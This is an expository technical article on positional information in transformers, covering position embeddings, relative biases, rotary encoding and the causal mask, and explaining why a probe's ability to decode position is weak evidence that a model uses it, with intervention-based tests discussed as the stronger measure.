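# Positional Information in Transformers: What Can Be Decoded and What the Model Uses

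## How position enters a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence or the pieces of an image. It turns each item into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and updates the vectors over many layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and it has since become the standard architecture for language models and much of computer vision. Positional information is whatever in the vectors, or in the operations on them, depends on where an item is in the sequence rather than on what it is. A simple classifier can often recover an item's position from its vector, but that doesn't show that the network uses the information. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, does not take order into account unless something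 supplies positional information. Both what can be decoded and what the network uses therefore depend on how that information is supplied.

### Tokens, patches and the residual stream

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a trained table gives each token its starting vector. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to images with the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels with patches $P$ pixels wide yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each of these patches has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a trained matrix maps to a vector. The model also puts an extra vector, the class token, before the patch vectors.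 The class token doesn't represent any part of the image, and the classifier predicts the image's label from the token's final state.

Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network works on each token separately, with the same weights for all of them. Neither part overwrites a token's vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \text{attention}_i(h), \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \text{feedforward}(h_i).$$

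*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "residual stream" for this running vector. In a network like the vision transformer, which rescales only the copy of the stream that each layer reads, anything added to the stream before the first layer, including position information, is still in the sum at the last layer unless a later update cancels it. This is true whether or not any later layer uses it.

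### Why plain attention ignores order

An attention head multiplies each token's vector $h_i$ by three trained matrices to get a query $q_i = h_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = h_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = h_i W_V$. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the scaled dot product $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the query. A softmax turns token $i$'s scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output for token $i$ is the weighted average of all the values. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the original model.

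The indices $i$ and $j$ only label the tokens here; their numerical values never enter the calculation. A short proof makes this exact, and it appears in much the same form in *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) and, for image models, in *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026). Stack the token vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, so that $PX$ is the same set of tokens in another order. Then $Q$, $K$ and $V$ become $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$, and

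$$A(PX) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{P\,QK^\top P^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)PV = P\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)P^\top P V = P\,A(X).$$

The middle step works because softmax treats each row separately, so the shuffling can come before or after it. The last step uses $P^\top P = I$. Reordering the input therefore reorders the output and changes nothing else, a property called permutation equivariance. The feed-forward network preserves this property because it applies the same function to every token. Without a position signal, "dog" has the same final vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

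Without position embeddings, shuffling the patches of an image would not change a vision transformer's class token output. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained such a model, describing its input as a "bag of patches". With a linear classifier fitted on five labelled images per class, it reached 61.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The same model with position embeddings reached 64.2%. So on this task, a network trained without layout information can still reach most of the accuracy of one trained with it.

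### Four sources of position

The oldest way to give a transformer position information is to add a position embedding $p_i$ to the content vector $x_i$ before the first layer, giving $h_i = x_i + p_i$. Vaswani and colleagues filled $p_i$ with sines and cosines of the position at many frequencies. They also tried learned embeddings and found nearly identical results. The vision transformer uses learned embeddings, one for each of the 196 patches and one for the class token. Because the embeddings form a small table and are added only once, an experimenter can zero or reorder its rows without changing a word or a pixel. Position information is harder to isolate after the first layer. The embedding passes through $W_V$ as well as through the queries and keys, so heads can copy one token's position into another token's vector, and the experimenter has to find which directions of the residual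 stream carry it.

Relative biases leave the token vectors alone and change the attention scores:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} + b_{j-i}.$$

T5, a language model from 2019, learns one number $b$ for each offset $j-i$ and shares it across layers. The later ALiBi scheme instead fixes the bias in advance as a penalty proportional to distance. Both schemes add biases to the matrix of scores and put no position vector in the residual stream, so an intervention edits the biases. *Set-LLM* (2025) points out that adding the same amount to every position changes no offset and therefore no score. *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020) gives the general rule that attention is unaffected by exactly those rearrangements that leave its position encoding unchanged. These are all permutations when there is no encoding, and shifts when the encoding is relative.

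Rotary encoding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed for language models, adds nothing to either the vectors or the scores. It splits each query and each key into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point about the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. Write $R_i$ for the whole set of rotations at position $i$. Because turning back by one angle and forward by another amounts to a single turn by the difference,

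$$(R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j) = q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j ,$$

with $q$ and $k$ as column vectors. The rotation at each token depends on its absolute position, but only the offset survives in the score. For a single pair that turns by an angle $\theta$ per position, the score works out as

$$(q_1k_1+q_2k_2)\cos((j-i)\theta) + (q_2k_1-q_1k_2)\sin((j-i)\theta).$$

Rotary embeddings do not rotate the values, so position can reach the residual stream only indirectly, by changing which tokens a head averages over. Image models need two coordinates. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) examines base-size rotary vision transformers in which each head has 32 planes of rotation, half turning with the patch's row and half with its column.

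A rotary model has no table of position vectors to edit, but an experimenter can edit the rotation angle separately for each layer, head and plane. Setting a rotation to the identity turns it off without changing the rest of the head's arithmetic. The difference matters in practice because so many current models are rotary. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls the method a core component of modern transformers in language, vision and 3D work. Vision models seem to vary more than language models in how they encode position. Among the 14 models compared in *Geometry without Position* (Shi, Birsak and colleagues, 2026), DINOv3 is rotary, CLIP and SigLIP2 add position embeddings, and BEiT and Swin use relative biases.

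The causal mask also gives language models that generate text positional information, although that is not its purpose. It sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$, so a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. The proof above therefore no longer holds. The first token can attend to one token and the hundredth to a hundred, and *Transformer Dissection* (2019) shows that masked attention is not permutation equivariant. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) gives a construction in which the first layer recovers absolute position from the mask alone. Deleting every position embedding from a language model therefore does not remove all positional information. The mask's contribution is hard to remove, because without the mask each token could also attend to the later tokens that the model has to predict.

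### The attention score in four terms

When position comes as an added vector, the attention score splits into parts. Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, write out the expansion for the first layer. With $M = W_Q W_K^\top$ and row vectors,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left( x_i M x_j^\top + x_i M p_j^\top + p_i M x_j^\top + p_i M p_j^\top \right).$$

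- Content–content, $x_i M x_j^\top$, is the score the head would give with no position signal. It can link a pronoun to a noun wherever the two stand.
- Content–position, $x_i M p_j^\top$, lets the content of token $i$ raise or lower attention to position $j$, whatever stands there. A head could use it to send the attention of every full stop to the start of the text.
- Position–content, $p_i M x_j^\top$, lets the place of token $i$ decide which content draws its attention. Patches in the top row of an image could attend more strongly to blue patches than patches in the bottom row do.
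- Position–position, $p_i M p_j^\top$, does not depend on the input. Once training ends it is a fixed table with one number for each pair of positions, and it can produce rules such as "attend to the previous token" or "attend to the patch above".

The position–position term can depend only on the offset between two tokens, even though the embeddings encode absolute positions. With sinusoidal embeddings and $M$ equal to the identity, the term is a sum of cosines of $(i-j)$ times the various frequencies, because $\sin a \sin b + \cos a \cos b = \cos(a-b)$. This sum peaks where $i=j$. If $M$ instead rotates each sine–cosine pair by the angle between adjacent positions, the peak moves to the neighbouring token. Sinusoidal embeddings therefore permit relative patterns beyond simple locality, which the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) describes as challenging for added embeddings. That description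 may be fair for learned embeddings, which come with no such identity.

Researchers disagree about how much the two mixed terms matter. Ke and colleagues plotted all four terms for a batch of sentences in BERT, a language model with learned embeddings, and found that the mixed terms looked uniform. When they dropped the mixed terms and gave positions their own projection matrices, the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 82.96 to 84.47. However, the redesign also changed how BERT treats its class token, so the gain cannot be attributed to removing the mixed terms alone. Shi and colleagues similarly calculate that, in vision models, the mixed terms are small in expectation and the position–position term dominates if content vectors average to about zero. But a mixed term can average to zero and still be large enough to affect attention between particular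 tokens.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, point out that content can interact with relative position in an additive scheme only through the mixed terms. They trained six-layer models to report the distance between two trigger words in random sequences. Rotary models did best, models with added embeddings came second, and models with T5-style biases, whose scores contain no mixed terms, failed entirely. One synthetic task is weak evidence about any given head in a large language model, but it seems reason enough not to discard the mixed terms in advance.

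The terms of the expansion are not perfectly separate even in the first layer, because rescaling before attention divides each token's vector by a factor that depends on both content and position. Deeper in the network, $h_i$ contains updates that mix the two, so making the same split requires estimating the position part, for instance by averaging the activations at each position over many inputs.

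The expansion does not apply at the input of a rotary model, because there is no position vector $p$. The score has only a content–content term, which includes a rotation. Attention can still favor certain offsets regardless of the words. Shi and colleagues show that if the queries and keys in one plane correlate with strength $\lambda$ on average, the expected score is $\lambda\cos((j-i)\theta)$.

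### Which position?

"Position" can refer to several quantities that are easy to confuse in an experiment. In "The nurse thanked Maria before Tom left", counting one token per word, "Maria" has token index 4 and "Tom" has token index 6, so the relative offset from "Tom" to "Maria" is −2. Their order indices among the names are 1 and 2. Adding "Yesterday" to the front raises both token indices by one but leaves the offset and the order indices unchanged. Inserting "lunch and" after "before" changes the offset to −4, but "Tom" is still the second name.

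A position in an image has both a row and a column. The vision transformer numbers its patches from left to right and top to bottom, starting from zero, so in a grid 14 patches wide, patch $n$ lies in row $\lfloor n/14 \rfloor$ and column $n \bmod 14$. Patches 13 and 14 are consecutive in the sequence but sit at opposite edges of the image, and patches 18 and 32 touch although their numbers differ by 14.

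Each encoding supplies some of these quantities directly and leaves the network to compute the rest. Added embeddings give the token index, relative biases and one-dimensional rotary encodings give the offset, and two-dimensional rotary encodings give offsets along rows and columns. None supplies the order index, because that depends on which tokens count as items of the same kind. However, language models seem to compute something like it. *Talking Heads* describes a three-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's activations that is used to pick out items by position.

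### Reading position and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier or regression, usually linear, trained to predict a property from a network's activations while the network stays frozen. To probe for patch position, a researcher runs many images through the model, records every patch's vector at some layer, and fits the probe to predict where each vector came from. Mannes and colleagues train one probe to predict the exact patch (196 options, 0.5% chance accuracy) and others to predict the row or the column (14 options, 7.1% chance accuracy). For models with added embeddings, they also fit regressions on the row and column coordinates. A probe's score measures how well a property can be recovered from the activations, but the network may not use that information.

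In an intervention, researchers change something inside the network during a run and compare the result with an unaltered run on the same input. Ablation removes a signal by setting it to zero or to its mean, or by projecting it out of the activations. An embedding permutation gives each position another position's embedding. A swap replaces part of one token's activation with the same part from another token or another input. In a rotary model, researchers can change a rotation angle instead. Mannes and colleagues, for example, switch off only the row rotations, in a chosen range of layers or in a single head. Researchers can then look for the effect in the model's final answer, such as an image label, or in a probe at a later layer.

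## What "decodable" means and why it is weak evidence of use

A claim that position is decodable is incomplete until it names a layer, a kind of probe, the data that tested the probe and a standard of comparison. Let $h$ be a token's activation at some layer and $z$ its position. A linear probe computes one score per position and picks the highest:

$$\hat z = \arg\max_k \,(w_k \cdot h + b_k).$$

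A researcher fits the weights $w_k$ and $b_k$ on one set of inputs and measures accuracy on another. Position is decodable at that layer by that kind of probe if the held-out accuracy exceeds that of a suitable control by more than sampling error. This definition does not refer to later layers or the model's output.

For position, held-out data means new images or texts, because every position also occurs in the training data. In their later experiments, Mannes and colleagues train vision probes on 600 of 1,000 images, use another 200 to choose when to stop training, and report accuracy on the last 200. If they had used the test images to choose the stopping point, as they did in earlier runs, accuracy would have been 0.1 points higher on average and at most 0.7 points higher.

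A probe's accuracy should at least be compared with chance, but that comparison isn't always enough. Photographs tend to have sky at the top, so a probe could guess a patch's row from its colour alone. Mannes and colleagues rule this out by shuffling the patch contents before the first layer while leaving the position embeddings in place. When they also set the embeddings to zero, the exact-position probe's accuracy falls to 0.5–0.6%, which is chance for 196 positions.

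Another control tests how much the probe learns for itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on). They assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained a second probe to predict these tags, which it can do only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the real accuracy minus the random-tag accuracy the probe's selectivity. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes have nearly equal accuracy on real tags, but their selectivities are 26.0 and 4.5 points. Hewitt and Liang add that a flexible enough probe, given enough data, can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the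 information in the input.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that activations cannot contain the information needed to predict the random labels. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, although the paper's other tests ranked it the most selective.

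This doubt matters a great deal for position. If each of the 196 positions gets its own random label in place of its number, an exact-position probe has the same task under different names. It will score the same on both, so its selectivity will be zero however well the activations encode position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this fact in a control for its study of language models' reasoning steps. The control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by decoding where in the chain an activation came from. Position is a nuisance in that study because it is easy to decode and could make a probe for another property look better than it is.

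### From reading position to relying on it

The usual inference from a successful probe has three steps:

- A probe can read position out of the activations at some layer.
- Whatever a probe can read there, training put there for a purpose.
- Later layers therefore rely on it.

Experiments with the right controls often show clearly that a probe can read position from a model's representations, but they are much weaker evidence that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested the step from decodability to use in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one model on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and another on the same amount of ordinary data. For one of the architectures they tried, probes for tense scored 82.79% on the first model and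 82.93% on the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

Much of that signal came from the pretrained word vectors that both models started from. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy fell to 63.07% and 63.75%, still above chance and about equal. In a synthetic version, models compared the first letters of two strings, and the experimenters inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could tell well above chance whether a string contained a "c", although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Ravichander and colleagues worked with older recurrent and bag-of-words networks, but their argument does not depend on the architecture.

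Even if training did put position there for a purpose, later layers may not rely on it. An early layer might use position to combine neighbouring patches, and the signal might then stay in the residual stream without any later layer using it. Work on other properties has found many cases where probe accuracy does not match the effect of intervening. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that linear probes decode many task variables from models that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, yet ablating the probes' directions has about the same effect as ablating random ones. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that intervening has its largest effect at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, but a probe for the distinction between vision and language is perfectly accurate at all 32 layers, so its accuracy cannot indicate which layer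 matters.

However, what can be decoded and what the model uses partly overlap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into many features and ranks them by their weight in a probe and by their influence on the model's output. Many features with high probe weight mainly affect the probe, but some also affect the model's behaviour.

### A toy case

A small example shows that position can be perfectly decodable yet have no effect on a model's output. Suppose a model has four positions and activations of four numbers. The first two numbers encode position, as $p_0=(1,0)$, $p_1=(0,1)$, $p_2=(-1,0)$ and $p_3=(0,-1)$. The other two, $(c_1,c_2)$, encode content. A later layer computes a function $g(c_1,c_2)$ of the content numbers alone. A linear probe can use the position codes as its weights, with $w_k=(p_k,0,0)$ and no bias.

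| Position | Activation | Probe's scores for positions 0, 1, 2, 3 | Output of the later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1,0,c_1,c_2)$ | 1, 0, −1, 0 | $g(c_1,c_2)$ |
| 1 | $(0,1,c_1,c_2)$ | 0, 1, 0, −1 | $g(c_1,c_2)$ |
| 2 | $(-1,0,c_1,c_2)$ | −1, 0, 1, 0 | $g(c_1,c_2)$ |
| 3 | $(0,-1,c_1,c_2)$ | 0, −1, 0, 1 | $g(c_1,c_2)$ |

The correct position always gets the highest score, so the probe is right every time, compared with 25% by chance. The output is the same in all four rows. Replacing $p_0$ with $p_2$ changes the probe's prediction from 0 to 2 but does not change the output.

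Real transformers normalise activations before a layer reads them, which could let position leak into the content numbers. If the normalisation only divides by length, there is no leak here, because every position code has length 1 and so the squared length of the activation is $1+c_1^2+c_2^2$ at every position. If $p_3$ were $(0,-2)$ instead, content $(1,1)$ would become about $(0.41,0.41)$ at position 3 and $(0.58,0.58)$ at the other positions, and this difference could affect the later layer's output.

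Standard layer normalisation can leak position into the content numbers, because it first subtracts the average of all four numbers. With content $(1,-1)$, that average is 0.25 at positions 0 and 1 and −0.25 at positions 2 and 3. Before any rescaling, the content becomes $(0.75,-1.25)$ at the first two positions and $(1.25,-0.75)$ at the last two. The later layer therefore receives some information about position even though it reads only the content numbers. If the position code uses three numbers instead of two, the four codes can be chosen to have equal length and each sum to zero, which removes the leak.

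### Why a probe finds position so easily

In a vision transformer with added embeddings, as in the toy case, the designers put position into the input. When the embedding table is initialized with random values, its 196 vectors already differ before training, and the residual stream carries them forward. Position can therefore be present in the residual stream even if training has found no use for it.

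A linear probe needs very little from these vectors. The squared distance between an activation $h$ and an embedding $p_k$ is

$$|h-p_k|^2 = |h|^2 - 2\,p_k\cdot h + |p_k|^2 .$$

The term $|h|^2$ is the same for every $k$, so choosing the nearest embedding means choosing the highest value of $p_k\cdot h - |p_k|^2/2$. This is a linear probe with weights $w_k=p_k$ and bias $b_k=-|p_k|^2/2$. It tells any 196 distinct vectors apart without error when no content is added, and it stays correct with content as long as the content doesn't push an activation more than halfway towards another position's vector. A trained probe can do better by relying on directions in which content varies little, and a 768-dimensional space has many of these.

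A high exact-position score thus shows that the positions have different vectors. It doesn't show whether neighbouring image patches have related vectors, or whether each vector is at the position it had when the rest of the network was trained.

### Permuting the embeddings leaves the probe untouched

Mannes and colleagues tested this by permuting the embeddings of trained models and probing the activations entering the third of twelve layers. The table gives their results for four base-size vision transformers, each named after its training method. Top-1 accuracy is the share of ImageNet photographs for which the model's highest-scoring label is correct.

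| Model | Probe: intact | Probe: permuted | Probe: zeroed | Top-1: intact | Top-1: permuted | Top-1: zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.6% | 81.16% | 28.50% | 24.88% |
| AugReg | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.5% | 78.6% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| SAM | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.6% | 81.0% | 23.1% | 40.0% |
| DINO | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.5% | no classifier | no classifier | no classifier |

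The supervised model loses 52.7 points of accuracy while the probe's score does not change. In a fifth model, DeiT-III, accuracy drops from 84.58% to 32.12%, but a probe still finds the exact position 99.7% of the time. The accuracies for AugReg and SAM come from 1,000 images each, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, so sampling error cannot explain drops this large.

Permuting the position embeddings damages the supervised and AugReg models almost as much as zeroing them, and it damages SAM more. Yet the probe's accuracy differs by more than 99 points between the two conditions, because it depends on whether each place has its own consistent vector, which a permutation preserves. The permutation does destroy the spatial arrangement, and the correlation between how similar two patches' activations are and how close the patches lie falls to about zero.

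The collapse in accuracy is good evidence that these models depend on which embedding goes with which place, and the paper's swaps of individual position features support the same conclusion. The probe's score is not evidence of this dependence, because it is the same whether the position signal fits the image or misleads the classifier. The score stays the same only if the probe is fitted to the permuted activations. A probe fitted to the intact model and then frozen would tend to predict the position whose embedding each patch had received, and most of its answers would be wrong.

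Position can become easier to decode while the model's performance falls. Mannes and colleagues examined a hybrid model trained with both added embeddings and rotary encodings. Turning off all its rotations raised the exact-position probe's score at the fifth layer from 85.1% to 88.6%, but lowered classification accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%.

### Language models trained without position encodings

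Finding position in the activations of a vision transformer is unsurprising when position embeddings are added to its input. Language models trained without position encoding seem like a better test, because if a probe finds position there, the network must have produced it. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained such a model with 1.3 billion parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens. It predicted text almost as well as a matching model with learned position embeddings, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.10 against 13.05.

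They then trained a small nonlinear probe on each layer's activations to predict the token index. After the first layer, the probe did no better than a random baseline. Within four layers it could recover approximate absolute positions, and by the middle layers its average error was about as small as for the model with learned embeddings. The predictions became less precise towards the end of a sequence, and all the models lost much of this information in their last layers.

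Haviv and colleagues thought the model had learned this, but they did not probe an untrained network. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) did so in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*. They froze a causal transformer at its random starting weights, fed it sequences of 512 random vectors instead of words, and trained a similar nonlinear probe. The probe recovered position better than guessing, and was more accurate in networks with more layers.

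The causal mask explains how this can happen. At random starting weights, attention is almost uniform, so the output at position $m$ is roughly the average of $m$ unrelated value vectors. Averaging more vectors cancels more of their variation. For activations of width $d$ and random weights with standard deviation $\sigma$, Chi and colleagues derive an output variance of

$$\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m}$$

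in each coordinate. With their settings, $d=768$ and $\sigma=0.02$, this is about 0.094 at the first position and 0.00094 at the hundredth. The residual stream passes the difference on. The formula also accounts for the blurring at later positions, because the variance halves between positions 1 and 2 but changes by only 0.2% between 511 and 512.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found a second trace of position in the similarity between nearby tokens. Two neighbouring tokens average nearly the same set of earlier vectors, so their outputs point in similar directions. For each token, they compared pairs of positions up to and including its own and counted how often the nearer one had the more similar activation. Random order would give 50%. In untrained six-layer networks, the figure was at least 97%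 after one layer of attention and at least 99% at the last layer. Training weakened this pattern. Networks trained on small tasks such as adding and reversing numbers scored between 80% and 95% after the first layer, and between 76% and 85% at the last.

Their probing results differ from Chi's. A nonlinear probe did poorly on the raw activations of an untrained network. A probe given only each token's cosine similarity to the last token did much better. They conclude that untrained networks contain information about relative position but not fixed absolute position. In trained networks, cosine similarity was still the best input at almost every layer, although the raw activations had become more informative.

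The two sets of results probably conflict less than they seem to, because the tests were different. Zuo and colleagues trained their probe on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested it on the digits 0 to 4, so nothing specific to the training digits could help it. Chi and colleagues drew their vectors for every token from one distribution. Zuo's similarity measure also compares two tokens, whereas an ordinary probe takes one activation at a time as input. When the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.02, the similarity pattern nearly vanished, falling to 55% after the first layer. The claim that untrained networks encode position is therefore too loose unless it specifies the probe's input, the test data and the initialisation.

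Haviv and colleagues also tested whether a trained model uses positional information. When they shuffled the words before a chosen token, the model's average prediction loss rose from about 4 to about 11. They conclude that the model uses the positional information it acquires. The result shows that word order affects the predictions, but not that the model uses the absolute position their probe decoded, because shuffling also changes which words are adjacent and breaks up phrases.

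### When decodable structure does count

The best reply to all this is that some structure would be hard to explain if the network never used it. Bayes' rule makes the reply precise. For an observation $D$,

$$\frac{P(\text{used}\mid D)}{P(\text{unused}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid \text{used})}{P(D\mid \text{unused})}\times\frac{P(\text{used})}{P(\text{unused})}.$$

If $D$ is a high exact-position score in a model with added embeddings, both probabilities in the middle fraction are close to one, so observing $D$ provides almost no evidence of use. If $D$ is an orderly arrangement that the starting weights lacked, the probability of seeing it without use is much lower.

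Learned embeddings offer a good reason to think so. Apart from weight decay, which shrinks them, training changes embeddings only through their effect on the model's error. In the toy case that effect is zero, so if the position codes had started out random, training would have left them random and the circle would never have formed. If a trained table gives neighbouring patches similar vectors, some layer very likely used those directions at some point in training.

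This reasoning holds only if training built the structure. The similarity pattern in causal language models does not meet this condition, because it also appears in an untrained copy of the same architecture. The structure must also not be a by-product of content, since neighbouring patches often look alike. The case is stronger when a model has limited capacity, because large models have more room for information that serves no purpose. In a synthetic experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, smaller networks solved the task as well as larger ones but encoded less of the irrelevant letter.

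Position remaining decodable in deep layers is weaker evidence of use than it might seem. A signal stays in the residual stream by default, and how long it remains readable depends on what later layers add. Mannes and colleagues found that the exact-position probe on the input to the last layer scored 8.1% for the supervised model and 91.3% for SAM. Yet the two models classify images about equally well, and permuting the embeddings lowers their accuracy by 52.7 and 57.9 points respectively. Late-layer decodability alone would have predicted a much larger difference in how much they depend on position. Persistence would be stronger evidence if the network had to actively maintain the signal, for example by restoring position after other updates had covered it.

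### Use without decodability

A failed probe also does not show that a model makes no use of position. At the fifth layer of one base-size rotary vision model, an exact-position probe scores only 28.4%. Across the four rotary models that Mannes and colleagues examined, probes for a patch's row or column are 95–100% accurate at the edge of the image but only 14–56% accurate in the middle. Yet replacing every rotation in that base-size model with the identity lowers the model's accuracy from 84.64% to 38.84%. Attention can use the offset between two patches even if neither patch's activation holds a readable absolute position.

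Similarly, Haviv and colleagues decoded absolute position less well from their language model with ALiBi, the fixed penalty on distant tokens, than from their model with no positional encoding. Yet the ALiBi model predicted text better, with a perplexity of 12.51 against 13.10. Its positional information enters through the attention scores, which a probe on the residual stream doesn't measure.

A probe can also be too simple to decode information that the model could use. In the untrained networks that Chi and colleagues analysed, the spread of the attention output changes with position, but its mean is zero everywhere. A linear probe would decode position poorly from this output because its average score for any answer would be the same at every position. A later nonlinear layer could still respond to the change in spread.

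Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one. That seems right when the probe is at least as flexible as the later layers and those layers have no other source of the property. Models with rotary position embeddings do not meet the second condition, because every attention layer applies the rotations again.

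## What it means for a model to use position

An activation encodes position $j$ if the part of it that varies with position has its usual value for $j$, regardless of which word or image patch the activation also encodes. A model uses position for a behaviour if changing only the encoded position from $i$ to $j$ changes the behaviour to what it would be if the word or patch were actually at $j$.

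Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives a similar account for any property of an input. She splits a system at an activation into an upstream part that produces it and a downstream part that turns it into an output. The system uses the activation's information about a property if reducing that information, without otherwise changing the activation, makes the output worse. She separately requires that an activation be able to misrepresent the property, so that the downstream part processes the input as though it had a property it lacks.

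The definition here makes misrepresentation part of the test for use. Many kinds of damage make an output worse, but few would produce the output that belongs to position $j$. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. Even if the paper is right about what counts as a representation, making an activation encode the wrong position is still a good experiment.

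### Measuring a switch

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, write $\mathrm{do}(Z=z')$ for an intervention that gives a property $Z$ a new value, and $\mathrm{do}(Z=0)$ for one that removes the property. The zero means "no value", not position 0. Let $Z$ be the reported position and $m$ a numerical score for the behaviour. If $x$ is an input with an item at $i$, and $x_{i\to j}$ is the same input with the item really moved to $j$, the effect of the intervention is

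$$E_{i\to j}(x)=\frac{m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=j))-m(x)}{m(x_{i\to j})-m(x)}.$$

An effect of 0 means no change and 1 means a full switch. The measure is defined only for inputs where the real move changes the score, since otherwise the denominator is zero.

Suppose a language model reads "Maria, Tom. The first name is" and its score for "Maria" exceeds its score for "Tom" by 4. With the names in the other order, the difference is −4. An experimenter keeps the original sentence but swaps the model's positional information for the two names. The effect of the swap is the change it causes in the difference, divided by the change caused by reordering the names. The effect is 1 if the difference falls to −4, and $(1-4)/(-4-4)=0.375$ if it falls only to 1.

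An effect of 0.5 is hard to interpret, because an intervention that breaks the model so that it scores the names equally also gives 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this weakness of score differences and recommend checking each answer's score separately. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) instead measures the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm it is supposed to implement. A broken model that picks at random from many answers would score low on this measure.

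The most direct way to change the reported position is to copy the position part of another activation. If $\Pi$ projects onto the directions that carry position, the edited activation is

$$h_a' = h_a - \Pi h_a + \Pi h_b .$$

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines an interchange intervention as replacing a representation with one from a second input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the definition to information spread over many numbers, by changing coordinates, making the replacement there and changing back. It is usually best to exchange the positions $i$ and $j$ of two items. If only the first item's position changes, two items are encoded at $j$ and none at $i$, which no ordinary input would produce.

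In a vision transformer whose only position signal is an added embedding, swapping two patches' embeddings before the first layer gives the same class token output as swapping the patches themselves. The effect is therefore 1 by construction wherever it is defined, and the experiment measures only how much the layout matters. Deeper in the network, where updates have mixed position with content, an effect of 1 is evidence about which directions later layers read.

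### Necessary, sufficient, present, correct

The statement that a model uses position can mean at least four things, and each needs its own experiment.

| Claim | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The signal is necessary | Remove it from a normal run | Behaviour gets worse, and more so than after removing a comparable signal |
| The signal is sufficient | Restore it in a run that lacks it | Behaviour recovers |
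| Its presence matters | Remove it, or replace it with another plausible position signal | Removal does harm that the replacement avoids |
| Its content matters | Compare a replacement that reports the right position with one that reports the wrong position | Only the wrong position does harm |

Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that needs two inputs. Corrupting either input breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary, but neither is sufficient because restoring only one in a run where both are corrupted does not bring the behaviour back.

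Whether a component is sufficient also depends on what else in the model is intact. Mannes and colleagues shuffled the patches of images, then replaced the last attention layer's output with its output from a run on the unshuffled images. In their supervised vision transformer, this restored 97–100% of the lost accuracy but little of the spatial structure. The copied output already reflected every earlier layer's processing of the unshuffled images, so the recovery does not show that the last layer uses position. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), which examines how a protein model predicts the start of a protein, uses a stricter test that sets every component outside a proposed circuit to zero and checks whether the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour.

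The presence of a position vector can matter because the model always received one during training. Later layers may rely on the vector's typical length or average direction, for example through normalisation, without relying on which position it encodes. Zeroing the vector would then hurt the model's performance, even though swapping it for any other position's vector would not.

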